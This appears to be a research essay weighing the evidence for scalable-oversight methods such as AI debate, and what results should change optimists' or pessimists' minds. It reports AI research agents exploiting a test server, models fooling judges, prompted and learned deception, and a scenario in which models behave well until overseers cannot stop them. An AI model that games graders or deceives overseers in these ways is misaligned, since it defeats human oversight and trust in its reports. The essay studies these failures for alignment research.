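Wen and colleagues remark that researchers usually publish their final successes and leave out promising ideas that failed. This can change the meaning of a published success considerably. Suppose again that a single attempt produces a gain with a probability of 0.3 if the agenda can succeed and 0.1 if it cannot:

- If a team made one attempt and it worked, belief should rise from 50% to 75%.
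- If the team made ten attempts and a reader knows only that at least one worked, belief should rise to 60%, because that was fairly likely either way.
- If the reader knows that one worked and nine failed, belief should fall to 24%.

All three readers might be looking at the same published experiment. The last figure is too low if the nine failures shared a flaw, but readers can only consider that if they know about the failures.

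It also matters why researchers abandoned an attempt. The team that tested debate on code and logic puzzles dropped three datasets because their answer keys were unreliable and four because the models had already mastered them. Neither reason depends on whether debate helped, so these choices should not bias the result much, whereas dropping a dataset because debate failed on it would. Wen and colleagues suggest that AI research agents could make records of abandoned attempts routine, since their logs include every failed idea by default.

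Tuning a protocol is a milder form of the same problem. Kenton and colleagues say that "some care and iteration are needed" to balance the debate game. Besides limiting the length of critiques, they tried a version that allowed draws, which did no better than the baseline. Such tuning is ordinary engineering, and a claim about a family of protocols needs only one version to work. But the researchers could use the true answers to see which versions worked, and developers working on fuzzy tasks could not. A test on a new subject with the rules fixed in advance would be more convincing than another improvement on the same mathematics problems.

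Limiting agents' access to the answers is difficult. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions stopped their agents from exploiting the test server only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. The researchers recommend searching for methods on several datasets and then testing those methods on entirely new ones.

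Protocols also change so quickly that an old failure may not apply to a new version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a debate protocol with a stronger kind of worst-case guarantee than prover-estimator debate has, based on dominant strategies, which are best for a player whatever the opponent does. Guan and Hou could not get small models to learn prover-estimator debate. Whether that result counts against the new protocol depends on why the models failed. Models too weak to produce relevant arguments would probably fail at the new protocol too, but if the old rules caused the problem, the new ones might remove it.

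Optimists should still give a new protocol lower odds of working than they gave the first one if several earlier protocols had good guarantees but failed in practice.

### What researchers said would count

Criteria stated in advance are useful because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. One of the clearest is Arcadia Alignment's view that debate training that fails on verifiable tasks will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. Suppose "almost certainly" leaves a 5% chance of success, and debate training has a 50% chance of working on verifiable tasks and a 40% chance of working on fuzzy ones if it does. Its overall chance of working on fuzzy tasks is then 22.5%. Failure on verifiable tasks would lower that to 5%, and success would raise it to 40%.

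The criterion may be slightly too strong. In Kenton's mathematics experiment, exposing a flaw did not always settle the verdict, though it might on some fuzzy tasks. So failure in one verifiable subject shouldn't count as failure in all, but failure across mathematics, code and logic would be hard for an optimist to explain.

Arcadia Alignment has also said it would consider its research successful if it learned when debate training is necessary, which protocols suit which subjects, whether any claims about the protocols hold in general, and how verifiable tasks compare with fuzzy ones. Confident negative answers would count too, so the group could succeed by showing that debate training is useless. This makes its criteria a good model for researchers who want their results to persuade both optimists and pessimists.

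Julian Michael set a stricter standard in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. An oversight method should raise non-experts to the level of experts, and training with it should make the model itself more accurate. Michael said researchers had so far shown only that the supervisor could become more accurate. In a later experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training did make the model slightly more accurate, which should have made anyone who shared Michael's view in 2024 more optimistic. Oversight methods have still mostly not raised non-experts to the level of experts, except in reading tests where the expert's only advantage is having read the story.

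*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* predicts that debates between stronger models will produce more accurate verdicts if models become better at refuting arguments as they become better at making them. Unless researchers measure refutation separately, they could explain away any failure by saying this condition wasn't met. Kenton and colleagues did something close to this measurement when they trained a critic on true answers and found that it had more knowledge than it could convey to the judge.

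*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that training on an easier substitute for a fuzzy task works only if doing well on the substitute reliably indicates doing well on the real task. Both this link and the performance itself must also carry over from training to deployment. The paper says it is unclear whether existing oversight proposals work on research tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. The paper's conditions for substitutes suggest that researchers could make gains on mathematics more persuasive by training several models with different methods and checking whether those that improve most on mathematics also improve most on a small set of real research tasks that experts have graded at great expense.

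### Results that would move each side

The table lists six possible results and who should change their mind if each experiment succeeded or failed.

| Possible result | If it succeeds | If it fails | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training improves fuzzy work, as graded by a stronger judge kept out of training | Pessimists should move somewhat, because these tasks most need oversight | Optimists about debate should move a lot if the same models had improved on verifiable tasks | Not with debate |
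| Debate training stays stable without word limits | Pessimists who think long arguments favour liars should move | Optimists should move if it also fails with much stronger judges | In preliminary runs, where accuracy collapsed |
| A weak-to-strong method clearly improves a production model | Pessimists should move a lot, because methods often fail to transfer | Optimists should move if the failure follows a serious search on that model | Once, with a gain within the noise |
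| Non-experts match experts by decomposing hard questions | Pessimists should move a lot, because few unsound methods would pass | Hardly anyone should move, because lack of time or practice could explain it | By Ought, whose groups fell far short |
| The benefit of oversight holds as the gap widens | Pessimists should move, because many expect it to shrink | Optimists should move a lot, because the agenda concerns large gaps | Partly, over modest gaps |
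| Oversight corrects deception that a model learned in training | Pessimists should move a lot, because this is close to the case they fear | Optimists should move a lot if the overseer had realistic help | Only with models told to mislead |

Kenton and colleagues suggest testing the trained model with a stronger judge. The more likely it is that the model has learned to fool both judges, as one of Liu's models did without a critic, the less a pass should move a pessimist. Suppose a model with a real improvement would pass 80% of the time, and one without would pass half the time. A pass would then raise a 50% chance that the improvement is real to only 62%. If expert readers checking a sample cut the pass rate for models with no real improvement to 10%, a pass would raise that chance to 89%.

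Testing how debate performs as the gap between judge and debaters widens requires more than two sizes of judge. On the programming problems, a smaller judge gained more from debate than one as large as the debaters, but in another pairing a judge with only four billion parameters gained nothing. The benefit may grow as the gap widens, then disappear once the judge can no longer follow the arguments. If so, experiments that test judges on only one side of that point could support either optimists or pessimists, depending on the side.

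Prompted deception is a poor substitute for learned deception. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Training restored its accuracy. The researchers think this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the instruction, which a pessimist could also expect. With a weak judge, however, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training.

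A commenter on Kenton's 2024 study proposed a way to measure how strongly a training method favours truth. Researchers would train a consultant to be convincing while letting it choose its side, then repeat the training with a small extra reward for bad answers. If a consultant that first argued for the correct answer switches sides, its earlier honesty depended on luck or on a very small advantage for truth. Researchers could run the same test on debate, increasing the reward until honesty fails. The reward needed would measure the margin of safety, and optimists and pessimists could predict it in advance.

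### Could any result count against optimism?

Scalable oversight needs only one successful method, which makes the agenda hard to refute. Suppose debate, weak-to-strong training and decomposition each have an independent 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 78%. If an experiment proved that debate could never work, that chance would still be 64%. An optimist can therefore accept a decisive failure of debate and reasonably remain optimistic.

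An optimist can best answer by naming an obstacle that all the methods would share. For example, trained models might learn to make mistakes that no feasible human or AI overseer notices, even with help, and might do this more reliably as they become more capable. If several well-funded groups found this with different methods, the three chances would no longer be independent, and all of them should fall.

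Optimists have also named results that would count against particular methods, such as many-turn debates failing on hard reading questions, or strong debaters failing to improve the verdicts of a much weaker judge who has the same information. Michael's view that debate needs investment on the scale of RLHF is harder to test, because almost any failure could be due to too little money. It would become testable if its supporters said how much investment would be enough.

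### Could any result count against pessimism?

Some pessimists expect a deceptive model to behave well in every experiment and betray its overseers only when they can no longer stop it. On that view, good behaviour in today's tests is likely anyway, so it provides little reassurance. But today's failures are also uninformative on that view, because the dangerous failure is expected later. A pessimist who dismisses every success for this reason can't cite judge hacking or small gains as support.

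A stronger answer is to specify a test that a dangerous model would find difficult to pass. One team could train a model to have a hidden aim, and a second team could try to remove it with an oversight method without being told what the aim was. The first team would then check whether any of the aim remained. A pessimist should accept repeated success as evidence that the method works, especially if the hidden aims became harder to find and the models more capable. That evidence still wouldn't apply to a model that could recognize and defeat the first team's final check.

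The commenter who worried that debate research would encourage risk-taking said that this view would be wrong if the fundamental problems they expect do not exist, or if imperfect oversight helps researchers solve alignment more than they expect. The first would become more likely if long training runs rarely produced arguments with flaws that neither debater could locate, even when such arguments would win. The second would become more likely if models trained with these methods made alignment discoveries that people could verify independently.

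The worry about risk-taking is a claim about how companies behave, so no accuracy score would settle it. Rohin Shah thinks the effect is usually small and compares AI safety research to seat belts, whose designers probably didn't spend much time asking whether drivers would become more reckless. The commenter thinks AI differs too much from cars for the comparison to help. Better evidence would be what developers do after a promising oversight result, such as whether they shorten other safety tests or release models they would otherwise have held back.
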